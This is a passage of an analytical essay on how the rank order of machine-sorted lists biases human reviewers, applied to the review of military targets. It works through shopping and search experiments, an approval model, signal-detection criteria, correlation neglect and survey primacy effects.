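The last column compares the effect of rank with that of Bonus A, the visible bonus. In the ranked group, moving a product down one place reduced its chance of being opened by the same amount as taking 0.55 points off Bonus A. The order was unrelated to Bonus A in every group, so products near the top did not look better than those lower down.

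People who know that the order is random have no reason to expect more from the first product than from the tenth. If they still prefer the first, the cause must be something other than belief in the ranking. Fong, Natan and Pantle call it a search cost, in which they include differences in attention and the habit of reading from the top down. They note in *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* that all ten products fitted on a standard screen, so habit may matter more here than physical effort.

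The method depends on participants reading and believing one sentence at the end of the instructions that said the products were in random order. The comprehension questions covered the payment rules and the two bonuses but not this sentence. If some participants missed it, belief in the ranking could account for part of the 0.3 points. But the group that was not told the order was random had the same result, so there was little sign that participants, even frequent online shoppers, arrived with beliefs about rank.

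The ranked group must therefore have formed its beliefs during the experiment. In the first task, rank had about the same effect in all three groups. Over the following tasks, the ranked group got better at picking a first product with a high Bonus B, gaining about 0.28 points more per task than the disclosed group. They learned this from little evidence, since they opened only about 21 products each across all ten tasks.

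### How large is the share of belief?

Dividing 0.3 by 0.55 suggests that effort and habit account for about 55% of the rank effect in the ranked group, and belief for the other 45%. In the 2024 draft, Fong and colleagues instead fitted a search model to the same data and attributed 65% of the gap between the first and tenth products to belief. They have since dropped this model, according to the online appendix to the later version, so the 65% figure should be treated with caution. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* has now appeared in *Management Science*, and its main conclusion is still that both causes exist.

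In the second study, 3,533 participants each completed 15 tasks with 20 products. Moving down one rank reduced a product's chance of being opened by 0.49 percentage points in the ranked group and by 0.32 points in the group told that the order was random. By this measure, belief accounts for only about 35% of the effect. This differs from the earlier estimate partly because belief mainly drew people to the first product, and averaging over all the ranks dilutes that effect.

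These shares would change with the quality of the ranking. The experimental ranking was very good because the hidden bonus largely determined each product's place. People would have learned less from a ranking less closely tied to the bonus.

### What happened after a secret change

In the second study, some participants saw ranked products for ten tasks and then, without warning, products in random order. In the 11th task, they opened the first product as often as people who still had a ranked list, and 50% more often than people who knew the order was random. This was expected, because they had not yet seen any sign of a change, but they also took several tasks to adjust, which is more informative.

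Other participants saw five tasks with ranked products. The researchers then moved the two worst products to the top, so the best place to start was the third product. Towards the end of the experiment, these participants were only about 2 percentage points more likely to start there than the group told that its order was random.

These delays can mislead a researcher who secretly shuffles a list and attributes all of the remaining rank effect to effort. Fong and colleagues tried this with participants whose list had switched to random order after five ranked tasks. Using the next two tasks, they estimated a difference in search cost between the first and twentieth products that was 1.8 times as large as the estimate from the group told that the order was random.

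They cite the Expedia data as a case where the same mistake is possible. If Expedia's customers trusted its recommendations, some of what Ursu measured as search cost was belief in the ranking. The experiment doesn't show that they did. Its participants saw an unfamiliar list with no named ranker, and they had no noticeable beliefs about its order until they gained experience. Expedia's customers had more reason to expect a helpful order, because the site told them the hotels were recommended, but nobody measured what they expected.

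### Belief without trust

Participants in the ranked group seem to have learned which ranks had high bonuses, a simpler belief than trust in the ranker. When they found a high Bonus B at a particular rank, they were more likely to open the product at that rank in the next task. Each extra 10 points raised the chance by about 6 percentage points. A high bonus had no clear effect on whether they opened the products just above and below. Someone who had worked out that the list ran from best to worst should have changed their expectations of those products too.

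The researchers also asked participants to predict Bonus B for the 1st, 10th and 20th products. After 15 tasks, the groups gave similar answers even though they had behaved differently. Fong and colleagues suggest that the question may have been confusing or the reward for a correct answer too small. Alternatively, people may have picked up a habit without forming a belief they could state. Either way, asking reviewers whether they trust a ranking may be a poor way to find out whether it affects them.

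Participants learned from immediate, exact feedback, as each click revealed a number. A target reviewer may not learn for months, if ever, whether an approved target was valid. Reviewers could still come to favour the top of a list, but only from what they see in the folders or what colleagues tell them about the machine.

An obvious objection to the experiment is that the rewards were small, so the researchers repeated it with 1,328 new participants who had about four times as much to gain from searching. They opened 0.27 more products per task, but rank had about the same effect. The sums were still tiny, so the result is weak evidence about decisions in which lives are at stake.

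### Reputation and visibility

Glick et al. (2014), who studied click rates, put more weight on belief than Ursu does, attributing most of the effect to the search engine's reputation. Click rates alone can't establish this, for the same reason they can't establish the trust model. The conclusion is still plausible for a well-known search engine, because people had used such engines for years by then, whereas participants in the shopping experiment had ten or fifteen tasks to learn from.

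By contrast, *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* finds in an experiment that display ads in a simulated online store worked mostly by making the product more visible. The ads also changed what people believed about the product's price and quality, and these beliefs affected what they searched for and bought. But shoppers know that a seller may have paid for an ad, so they have less reason to treat it as a recommendation than they would a high rank.

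These results are easier to reconcile if the share of the effect that comes from belief depends on the list. Belief should matter more when people have long experience of a ranker that is usually right, and less when the list is new or its maker has something to sell. A military reviewer who has used the same system for a year is more like a regular search engine user than like a participant in the first shopping task.

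### If people must open every item

All of these studies mainly measure how people decide what to open. A reviewer who has to open every item doesn't make that decision, which removes the most direct way for either effort or belief in the ranking to have an effect.

Ursu's result then suggests that approvals would depend little on rank. The lack of disclosure weakens her case that effort is the cause, but it is useful here because Expedia's customers may have believed in the ranking. If they did, the constant booking rate suggests that their belief stopped mattering once they had opened a hotel, unless selection hid the effect. But most of them clicked on only one hotel, and they were choosing where they themselves would sleep. A reviewer opening the 20th folder of the day may read it less closely than those customers read a hotel's page.

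The shopping experiment can't show whether belief in the ranking affects how people judge an item after opening it, because opening a product revealed exactly what it was worth. Participants who opened at least two products chose the best of them 93% of the time. A reviewer has to interpret the evidence in a target folder, so a high rank could still make them more likely to approve a doubtful case.

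Effort could also affect how closely reviewers read each item. Fong and colleagues ran a pilot with 89 people in which opening a product was free. Even so, the groups opened between 4.5 and 7.4 of the 20 products on average, and people opened all 20 in only 12% of tasks. They could stop whenever they liked, unlike a reviewer who must return a verdict on every item. Requiring reviewers to open every folder would make them click on all of them, but each reviewer would still decide how long to read.

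If Glick and his colleagues are right about reputation, its influence after a reviewer opens an item should depend on how well they can judge the evidence. A searcher who chooses a website based on the search engine's reputation can then read the site and form their own opinion. A reviewer who opens a folder and finds only a machine's score, or an image they can't interpret, has little besides the ranking system's reputation to go on.

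## What approval rates would each cause produce?

Clicks gather at the top of a list partly because people stop early and partly because the items compete with each other. Neither happens when a reviewer must give a verdict on every item. The items would compete again if the reviewer had a quota, such as five approvals per batch, because the reviewer would have to choose a few items from the list.

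Uneven scrutiny and belief in the ranking both still apply when people approve items one by one instead of choosing which to click. Click models don't predict how either would affect approvals, because they have no term for a decision on an item that nobody examined. The model below adds that term. Its predictions are new derivations rather than published results, and the numbers are illustrative.

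### The approval model

The probability that a reviewer approves an item at rank k is

P(approve) = θₖ × ε + (1 − θₖ) × q.

Here θₖ is the chance that the item gets real scrutiny, ε is the approval rate after scrutiny, and q is the share of unscrutinised items that the reviewer approves. Unless stated otherwise, ε is 0.90 for valid items and 0.10 for invalid ones, as for the balanced reviewer with a d′ of 2.56. If a reviewer scrutinises 70% of the items at some rank and approves the rest, the approval rate is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 93% for valid items and 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 = 37% for invalid ones.

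Clicks are the case where q = 0, since nobody clicks a result without examining it. A missing click is therefore ambiguous because the user may have rejected the result or never examined it, as Oosterhuis points out in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2023). If q = 1, reviewers approve every item they don't examine, so a rejection shows that the reviewer examined the item, but an approval doesn't show whether they did.

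Researchers who study perception use the same formula for lapses, which are errors unrelated to what the person or animal is looking at. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes the traditional version, in which an animal attends on some trials and guesses on the others. The paper favours another explanation, that animals sometimes pick the less promising option to find out more. Target reviewers have less reason to explore, because they may never learn whether an approval was right.

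The formula assumes that a reviewer either examines an item fully or not at all, but a hurried reviewer may skim every folder and pick up some of the evidence. If skimming reduced d′ to 1.5 and the reviewer had no bias toward approving or rejecting, the approval rates would be 77% for valid items and 23% for invalid ones. Skimming therefore also brings the two rates closer together, though more gradually than skipping items does.

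### The default verdict

The value of q depends partly on the procedure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. If a target needs active approval, it should wait when nobody reviews it, so q = 0. If it goes ahead unless somebody objects, q = 1.

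*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify "approval fatigue" as a weakness of AI agents that ask for permission before acting. Users get used to the prompts and start to approve without scrutiny, so their q is close to 1 even though they formally approve each action. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be saving their scrutiny for fewer occasions.

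Software can also set the default. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. (A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, which is unrelated to the software's default.) Participants had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, and when time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. For those requirements, q was 1, whatever the participants would have decided.

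The choice of default can matter a great deal. *Social Care Insurance* reports a comparison of employees a year after they joined a US company. In the company's retirement plan, 86% took part when new employees were enrolled unless they opted out, compared with 49% when they had to opt in.

In the approval model, changing q from 0 to 1 raises the approval rate by 1 − θ, the share of items that get no scrutiny. If the model applies to the retirement plan, the 37-point difference means that 37% of employees never actively decided, and that 78% of the 63% who did decide wanted to join (49 ÷ 63).

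This calculation assumes that the default did not influence people who thought about the decision, which may be wrong. *Framing the Default* lists three reasons people accept defaults: it takes less effort, they read the default as a recommendation, and they tend to keep things as they are. Only the first is clearly neglect. If reviewers read an already ticked "approve" as a recommendation, they would also be more lenient towards items they do scrutinise. The default would then raise ε as well as q, and the difference between the two defaults would overstate neglect.

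### Four patterns of approval

The two causes can combine with different defaults. In the table, each arrow runs from the top of the queue to the bottom.

| Case | Items scrutinised | Valid items approved | Invalid items approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention falls, approve by default | 90% → 50% | 91% → 95% | 19% → 55% | 72 → 40 points |
| Attention falls, reject by default | 90% → 50% | 81% → 45% | 9% → 5% | 72 → 40 points |
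| Trust makes the reviewer lenient at the top | 100% throughout | 97% → 90% | 25% → 10% | 72 → 80 points |
| Trust replaces scrutiny at the top, approve by default | 50% → 90% | 95% → 91% | 55% → 19% | 40 → 72 points |

When attention declines down the list and the default is approval, approvals rise towards the bottom, whereas clicks fall. If 80% of the items at every rank were valid, the overall approval rate would rise from 77% at the top to 87% at the bottom. An analyst looking for the pattern seen in clicks would conclude that low-ranked items were not at a disadvantage, while the reviewer was approving more than half of the invalid items at the bottom.

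Rejection by default produces the familiar downward slope in approval rates. It also makes the reviewer look careful, because invalid items are less likely to be approved at the bottom than at the top. But the reviewer also rejects 55% of the valid items at the bottom.

In the third case, the reviewer scrutinises every item but demands less evidence for high-ranked ones. The criterion is −0.60 at the top and 0 at the bottom, while d′ stays at 2.56. This is the closest equivalent of trust bias in the click models, where trust mainly adds clicks on irrelevant results near the top. Similarly, the lower criterion raises the approval rate by 15 points for invalid items and 7 points for valid ones.

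Trust can also reduce scrutiny. A reviewer who thinks the machine has already checked its best candidates may approve them unread and save time for the doubtful ones further down. Invalid items are then approved most often at the top, where the rate is 55%. Someone who measured only the time spent on each folder would attribute these approvals to limited attention, even though trust in the ranking caused them.

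### What the slope and the gap show

A falling approval rate doesn't identify the cause, because it appears in three of the four cases, one due to limited attention and two due to trust. Limited attention can make the rate rise or fall, depending on the default. A rising rate suggests neglect with approval by default, but a reviewer who distrusted the machine's top-ranked items could also produce one.

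The approval gap is more informative, because q cancels out when we subtract the approval rate of invalid items from that of valid ones:

approval gap = θₖ × (ε⁺ − ε⁻).

Here ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the approval rates of scrutinised valid and invalid items. Reviewers can't tell valid items from invalid ones without scrutinising them, so the overall gap in approval rates between valid and invalid items comes entirely from the scrutinised ones. With the usual values, this gap is 80 percentage points times the share of items scrutinised. It therefore shrinks at the bottom of the list if attention runs out, and at the top if trust replaces scrutiny.

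A change in the criterion can also narrow the gap between approval rates for valid and invalid items. Suppose a reviewer who trusts the ranking is neutral about high-ranked items and suspicious of low-ranked ones, so the criterion rises from 0 to 0.60 down the list. Approvals fall from 90% to 75% for valid items and from 10% to 3% for invalid ones. The gap narrows from 80 to 72 points even though the reviewer's attention never lapsed. Calculating d′ at each rank would distinguish this shift from a lapse in attention, because d′ is 2.56 at both ends of the list.

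In the two cases where attention falls, d′ calculated from the approval rates drops from 2.22 to 1.52, even though the reviewer's sensitivity on the items they look at stays at 2.56. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* warns that ignoring lapses can bias sensitivity estimates in this way. When attention falls and the default is approval, the calculated criterion also shifts from −0.23 to −0.89, as if the reviewer had become more lenient, although their actual threshold stays the same.

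Obviously invalid items would help separate neglect from leniency, because lapses are easiest to detect on easy trials. Suppose an invalid item's average impression is four standard deviations below the neutral threshold. Reviewers who relaxed their criterion by 0.60 would still approve it less than once in a thousand times. Under neglect with approval by default, they would approve it half the time at the bottom of the queue.

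If the reviewer treats all unscrutinised items the same way, the opposite verdict gives another test of whether attention or trust causes the bias. When the reviewer approves every unscrutinised item, all rejections come from scrutinised ones. If only attention varies, then with the usual values the reviewer rejects valid items one ninth as often as invalid ones at every rank (9% against 81% at the top, 5% against 45% at the bottom). If trust relaxes the criterion, the ratio changes from one twenty-fifth at the top (3% against 75%) to one ninth at the bottom (10% against 90%). When the default is rejection, the same test works with approvals, as it does with clicks.

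### A flat line can hide neglect

Suppose the reviewer approves half of the items they don't scrutinise, and half of the items at every rank are valid. If scrutiny again falls from 90% to 50%, approvals of valid items fall from 86% to 70%, and those of invalid items rise from 14% to 30%. The overall approval rate is 50% at both ends of the queue. It would still be 50% if scrutiny fell to zero and the reviewer approved items at random.

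This happens whenever q equals the approval rate of scrutinised items. If 90% of the items were valid, the reviewer would approve 82% of those they scrutinised (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10). If they also approved 82% of the rest at random, the overall approval rate would stay at 82% however many items they neglected. A tired reviewer could do this unintentionally by continuing to approve at the rate that had seemed right earlier in the day.

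Two opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose fatigue multiplies the chance of scrutiny by 0.9 at the top of the list and 0.5 at the bottom, and trust multiplies it by 0.5 at the top and 0.9 at the bottom. The reviewer then scrutinises 45% of the items at both ends. If the default is approval, the reviewer approves about 96% of valid items and 60% of invalid ones at both ends. The approval rates would show no position bias even though the review was poor.

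So far we have assumed that q is the same at every rank, but a reviewer who trusts the ranking might approve unread items near the top and reject unread items near the bottom. The perception researchers' model allows for something similar, since an animal that isn't attending may choose whichever answer is more likely in general. If the reviewer scrutinised 70% of items at every rank, approval rates would fall from the top to the bottom of the list, from 93% to 63% for valid items and from 37% to 7% for invalid ones. The gap between valid and invalid items is 56 points at both ends, and the calculated d′ is 1.81. On these figures alone, we couldn't distinguish this reviewer from one who read everything but had lower sensitivity and was more lenient towards high-ranked items.

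### The slope without any bias

A good ranking makes approval rates fall from the top of the list to the bottom even if the reviewer ignores rank. Suppose 95% of items at the top are valid, compared with 60% at the bottom, and a reviewer scrutinises every item by the same criterion, approving 90% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones. The reviewer would approve 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of items at the top and 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58% at the bottom. This 28-point drop is due entirely to the higher share of valid items at the top.

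Measuring bias requires separating this baseline from the effect of rank. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines when this is possible for clicks. It analyses two-tower models, in which one neural network estimates how relevant an item is and another estimates the effect of its position. The model adds the two estimates on a log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a click to the probability of no click).

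On that scale, approval rates of 86% and 58% are 1.82 and 0.32. If the same items always appear at the same ranks, the difference of about 1.5 could come from the items, the ranks, or any mixture of the two. These explanations all fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Hager and colleagues show two ways to solve this problem. One is to observe the same items at different ranks. The swaps must link all the ranks, but not every item has to appear at every rank. If some items appear at both the first and second ranks and others at both the second and third, the analyst can compare the first with the third. In American vetting, several intelligence agencies vote on each candidate, so giving each agency a different order would create the necessary swaps even if a target goes through review only once.

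The other way is to compare similar items at different ranks, such as two bridges ranked 3rd and 15th with equally recent photographs. This assumes that items with similar recorded features are similarly good. It fails if the ranker used information that the record leaves out, because the bridge ranked 3rd may be the better one.

Applying a two-tower model to approvals would cause a further problem, because the model assumes that a rank shifts the log-odds equally for every item. A lenient criterion at the top roughly fits this assumption, but neglect with approval by default does not, since the log-odds rise between the top and the bottom by 0.63 for valid items and 1.65 for invalid ones. Hager and colleagues find that a good ranking does no harm when the model describes people's behaviour correctly, but can amplify bias when the model is wrong and its errors are related to where the items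 appear.

A later, independent finding on which items were valid would remove most of the difficulty. The unbiased reviewer approves 90% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones at every rank, so the slope disappears once the analyst separates the two groups. Some slope may remain if the ranker prefers strong evidence, because it then puts valid items with little evidence in their folders at the bottom, and an unbiased reviewer would approve fewer of those. Even a narrowing gap is therefore proof of bias only if the items at different ranks are equally hard to judge.

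### When following the rank is right

If high-ranked items really are more likely to be valid, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand less evidence for them. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the most correct verdicts. In the terms used here, it is

c = ln(share of invalid items ÷ share of valid items) ÷ d′.

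For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56, the unbiased list above gives these results:

| | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are valid | 95% | 60% |
| Best criterion for accuracy | −1.15 | −0.16 |
| Valid items approved | 99% | 93% |
| Invalid items approved | 45% | 13% |
| Correct verdicts | 97% | 90% |

With a neutral criterion, 90% of verdicts would be correct at both ends of the ranking. Following the rank makes the reviewer more accurate, mostly at the top, but it also means approving nearly half of the invalid items there. Among 1,000 items at the top, the neutral reviewer rejects 95 valid items and approves 5 invalid ones. The reviewer who follows the rank rejects about 7 valid items and approves about 22 invalid ones.

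Most people would consider wrongly approving a target much worse than wrongly rejecting one. Maniscalco and colleagues emphasise that a criterion is optimal only for a particular goal. If one mistake is worse than the other, the reviewer should add ln(Q) ÷ d′ to the criterion, where Q is how many times as bad a wrong approval is as a wrong rejection. If Q is 19, the best criterion becomes 0 at the top and 0.99 at the bottom. The reviewer would then approve 90% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones at the top, and 61% of valid items and 1% of invalid ones at the bottom.

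The extra caution raises the criterion by the same amount at every rank, so the difference between top and bottom is still 0.99. High stakes justify a stricter review throughout, but an informative rank is still relevant.

The lenient reviewer in the table of four cases might therefore be doing nothing wrong. If approving an invalid item is as bad as rejecting a valid one, a criterion of −0.60 at the top and 0 at the bottom is optimal when about 82% of the top items and half of the bottom ones are valid. If only half of the top items are valid too, the same reviewer is too lenient at the top. Approval rates for valid and invalid items show how much a reviewer defers to rank, but whether that is too much depends on how many items at each rank are valid.

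A reviewer who is worse at judging the evidence should rely more on the rank, because the formula divides by d′. With a d′ of 1, the most accurate policy at the top of this list is to approve more than 99% of items, valid or not, which looks the same as rubber-stamping. But a review that approves almost everything adds almost no information to the ranking, so it would make more sense to improve the evidence or skip the review.

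Reading the top items less closely can even be sensible. Suppose a reviewer of the same list approves by default and has time to scrutinise 70% of the items on average. If scrutiny falls from 90% at the top to 50% at the bottom, the reviewer approves about 1 invalid item per 100 items at the top and 22 per 100 at the bottom. If scrutiny instead rises from 50% at the top to 90% at the bottom, the figures are about 3 and 8. The reviewer catches more invalid items this way because most of them are at the bottom. The advantage disappears if the share of valid items is the same at both ends.

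All of this applies only if rank predicts validity. In the American procedure, a board ranks targets by priority, and an important target may not be well documented. A senior commander in hiding might be at the top of the list with thinner evidence than a radar station at the bottom. If priority and validity are unrelated and errors are equally harmful at every rank, the best criterion is the same throughout the list, so it is a mistake to be more lenient at the top.

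### Counting the ranker's evidence twice

If the review is supposed to be an independent check, even a good ranking should not influence it, because whoever uses the result already has the ranking.

Suppose a commander sees that a reviewer has approved the target at the top of the list above. If the reviewer ignored the rank and used a neutral criterion, about 1 in 172 approved targets at the top would be invalid. If the reviewer used the rank to make the most accurate verdicts, about 1 in 43 would be invalid. In that second case, a commander who wrongly believed that the check was independent would underestimate the share of invalid targets by a factor of about four.

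The reviewer in this example acted rationally. The error comes from treating the rank and the approval as separate evidence when the approval already reflects the rank. A reviewer who makes the final decision should take an informative rank into account, but one who provides a check for someone else should ignore the rank or report how much they relied on it. The vetting agencies in the American procedure are closer to the second kind of reviewer, and they mostly vote before the board has ranked the targets.

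Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. A machine may have ranked a target highly because of a photograph that is also in the folder. If the reviewer finds the photograph convincing and then treats the high rank as further support, they have counted the photograph twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the problem by treating evidence as a pool of separate cues. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The same six researchers give the best weights in a second paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. For the AI's signal, the weight is

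w = τH × (1 − λ) ÷ (τH − τA × λ²),

where τH and τA (tau) measure how much information the human and the AI have. Suppose a reviewer has ten equally informative cues and the ranker has four. If they share none, the ranking deserves a weight of 1. If they share two, it deserves 0.56. If all four of the ranker's cues are also in the reviewer's folder, it deserves no weight at all.

Suppose the reviewer relies on ten cues and would be right 90% of the time without the ranking, and valid and invalid items are equally common. If the reviewer gives full weight to a ranking based on four of those cues, accuracy falls to 88.7%. If the ranker used just one of them, accuracy falls to 89.2%. A better-informed ranker can therefore make the reviewer less accurate, which Kong and colleagues show can happen to someone who fully trusts the AI once the overlap is above one half. The harm disappears if the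 ranker used all ten cues, because counting every cue twice gives the same verdict as counting each one once.

These losses are small, and the model may overestimate them for a ranked list because it assumes that the AI communicates the full strength of its evidence, whereas a rank only shows that one item looked better than another. But the overlap could be high in target review, since the ranker and the reviewer may use the same images and reports. Kong and colleagues also show that the overlap need not fall as an AI improves. If the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap is the share of the pool that the human already has.

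It is less clear whether reviewers would give a ranking too much weight. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI, and estimate that participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That information overlapped little with what participants already had, so the data could barely show whether they noticed the overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight overall and ignored how far those predictions depended on information they already had.

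The two mistakes can partly offset each other. In the example with four shared cues, a reviewer who gives the ranking half weight is right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% at full weight, so persuading this reviewer to trust the ranking more would make the verdicts worse. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is large enough, people who ignore the overlap decide better without seeing the AI's signal at all. That would mean hiding the rank from a reviewer whose folder contains all the underlying evidence.

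## Does the order effect survive when people must answer for every item?

A direct test would give two groups the same list, ask one group to pick from it and the other to judge every item, and compare how much the order affected each group. Survey researchers have run such experiments, but with unranked lists. Some search experiments do use a ranker and come close to this test by having participants click one result and then judge results that the researchers select.

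### Clicking a result and rating it

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) reports three online experiments with 3,196 participants in the United States. Each participant saw a question about Covid-19 with ten search results, and clicked the result they would use to answer the question. The researchers shuffled the accurate results for each participant and, for most participants, put one piece of misinformation among the top three.

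The page then reappeared with one result highlighted in red and the others greyed out. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that this result was trustworthy or, in the later experiments, that it came from a trustworthy source. Each participant rated three results in the first experiment and one in each of the others. The researchers balanced the selection so that they had ratings of both clicked and unclicked results.

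As usual, people clicked less on lower-ranked results. Each step down the page lowered the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%, with little variation between experiments (15% to 17%). At that rate, the odds at the tenth rank are about a fifth of those at the first (0.84⁹ = 0.21). The third experiment also tested two warning banners. The odds fell by 14% per rank with one banner (95% confidence interval 9% to 18%) and by 21% with the other (16% to 26%).

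But rank had no significant effect on trust in accurate results, whether participants had clicked them or not. Other things did affect the ratings:

| Comparison | Difference in trust rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate results: clicked or not clicked | 0.69 points higher if clicked |
| Misinformation or accurate result | 1.56 points lower for misinformation |
| Accurate results: warning about the sources' reputation or no warning | 0.23 points lower with the warning |
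| Accurate results: higher or lower rank | No significant difference |

The article's text gives no slope or confidence interval for the effect of rank on trust, but its other results allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the experiments could have missed. The comparison of clicked and unclicked results, based on about 4,000 ratings, implies a standard deviation in ratings of about 1.1 points. With that spread, a difference of about 0.2 points between the first and tenth results would probably have been statistically significant.

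If a trust rating works like the impression in signal detection theory, 0.2 points is 0.18 standard deviations. For the balanced reviewer described earlier, a shift of that size would raise approvals of invalid items from 10% to about 14%, and of valid items from 90% to 93%. The experiments could have missed an effect that small. But they would almost certainly have detected a shift as large as the lenient reviewer's in the approval model, who lowered the criterion by 0.60 standard deviations at the top of the list, or about two thirds of a point on this scale.

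Selection may also have hidden a small effect, as it could have in Ursu's hotel data. Clicked results from low ranks were probably better than most, and unclicked results from high ranks worse, so among both clicked and unclicked results, lower-ranked ones would look more trustworthy. If people clicked results because they trusted them, the 0.69-point difference implies a distortion of roughly 0.1 points from top to bottom, which could hide a real effect of that size.

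According to Williams-Ceci and colleagues, an earlier study by Haas and Unkel (2017) also asked people to rate single results but did not manipulate their rank. But the abstract of the 2017 paper lists ranking among the things that varied, along with the type of website and the source each result cited, and includes the influence of ranking on the ratings among the study's questions. Both descriptions could be right if the rated results were at different ranks but the researchers had not assigned those ranks at random. The 222 students mostly chose results by rank, while the type of website and the cited source strongly affected how credible they found each result.

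### What a trust rating leaves out

Highlighting a result makes people look at it. This removes much of the effect of limited attention, so the researchers could test the effect of belief in the ranking. Most participants also trusted the ranker. In the first experiment, 78% of those who saw a Google page said they trusted Google. People can evidently trust a search engine without having more confidence in the results it puts first.

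Rank made no difference even in the later experiments, where it should have mattered most because people had little else to go on. The second experiment attached unfamiliar sources to the results, and the third also used questions on which medical experts disagreed, such as whether wearing two masks helps. The average rating of accurate results fell from 3.41 in the first experiment to 2.81 in the second and 2.55 in the third. The lack of a rank effect under these conditions counts against the idea that people fall back on rank whenever they can't judge the evidence.

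However, participants were rating trust, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that people take a high rank as a sign that a result is relevant, not that it is trustworthy. Someone can think Google is good at finding pages about masks and still see no reason to believe the first result more than the fifth. The researchers also collected relevance ratings, but used them only to check how closely they matched the trust ratings.

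The null result may therefore carry over to a list sorted by military priority, because a target's priority doesn't indicate whether the evidence for it is sound. The result is much less reassuring if a machine sorts targets by its confidence that each one is valid, because the reviewer has to judge that same question.

Trusting a source is also different from judging that an item is correct. An analyst may trust a satellite image and still doubt that the building in it is a command post. But the participants did not separate the two much. Their ratings of trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.93 in the first experiment, and at 0.81 and 0.84 after the researchers reworded the question to distinguish them.

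A bigger gap is that the null finding covers only accurate results, whereas trust bias and a lenient criterion mainly benefit bad ones. The misinformation in these experiments never appeared below the third rank, so nobody could compare trust in it at the top and bottom of the page. Much of it was also blatant, such as the claim that Covid is a hoax, and even a more lenient reviewer would reject items like that. Testing leniency requires invalid items that are hard to distinguish from valid ones.

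Finally, a rating doesn't capture how confident a reviewer must be to approve a target. Two reviewers may both be moderately confident in a target, yet one may approve it while the other holds it. Rank could influence that decision without changing anyone's confidence, for example if a high-ranked target is easier to defend to a superior. In these experiments, rank affected what people chose but not how much they trusted it. The simplest explanation is that they read from the top and stopped at a good enough result, but the data don't prove this was the only reason.

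### Ticking boxes or answering yes and no

Online surveys often ask people to select every item on a list that applies to them. They can instead ask for a yes or no on each item. The select-all format resembles a choose-one task, while the yes/no format resembles item-by-item approval. Survey researchers call the tendency to choose items near the top a primacy effect. The options aren't presented as a ranking, so their order should give people no reason to think the top items are better, and studies of these formats are evidence only about attention.

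*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes experiments that the Pew Research Center ran on its panel of American adults. In 2018, 4,581 people reported which of six bad experiences, such as being overcharged by a mechanic, had happened to them. They then reported which of six others had happened to them or someone in their immediate family. A randomly chosen half got select-all lists, and the other half got yes/no questions. A 2017 survey of 4,867 people made the same comparison with descriptions of their character and politics.

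The table shows each case's primacy effect, which is the share of people who said yes to the item they saw first minus the share who said yes to the item they saw last.

| Question | Select-all list | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences, self or family | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Bad experiences, self | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Character | 14.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Politics | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

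Requiring an answer on every item eliminated a large order effect on the character question but made almost no difference on the other three questions. The average effect fell from about 6 points to 2, almost entirely because of the character question. Judging by the margin of error for the whole 2018 sample (2.4 points), each figure could be off by four or five points. The change on the character question is too large to be chance, but the 2-point effects could easily be zero.

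The question about family experiences is the clearest case of an order effect surviving in a yes/no format. People may have thought less carefully about the later items and said no by default. If 40% would have said yes to an item after proper thought, a drop of 6.4 points from the first item to the last would mean that the share of answers given without any thought rose by 16 percentage points (6.4 ÷ 40). This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest drop in yes answers could reflect a larger loss of scrutiny.

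Lau and Kennedy also examined 21 surveys from 2015 to 2018, which contained 40 select-all questions and 25 sets of yes/no questions. The average primacy effect was 3 points for the select-all questions and 0 for the yes/no sets. Lau and Kennedy treat this comparison as tentative because the two kinds of question covered different topics and may have had lists of different lengths. Order may also still have mattered for some yes/no sets, even though the average effect was 0. The 25 sets include the family question from the experiment, which had a 6.4-point effect, but if each set counts equally, that adds only about a quarter of a point to the average (6.4 ÷ 25).

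### More thought or more agreement?

People say yes more often when they have to answer for each item. In the 2018 experiment, the yes/no format raised the share of people reporting each bad experience by an average of 8 percentage points. The largest increase was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, from 36% to 52%.

Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed experiments comparing the two formats and found that yes/no questions increase endorsement levels "by a factor of 1.42". Their abstract doesn't define the factor. If it is a ratio of rates, as the wording suggests, an item that 40% of people tick on a list would get a yes from 57%. If it is a ratio of odds, which is common in meta-analysis, it would get a yes from 49%. The format had little effect on which items were the most popular.

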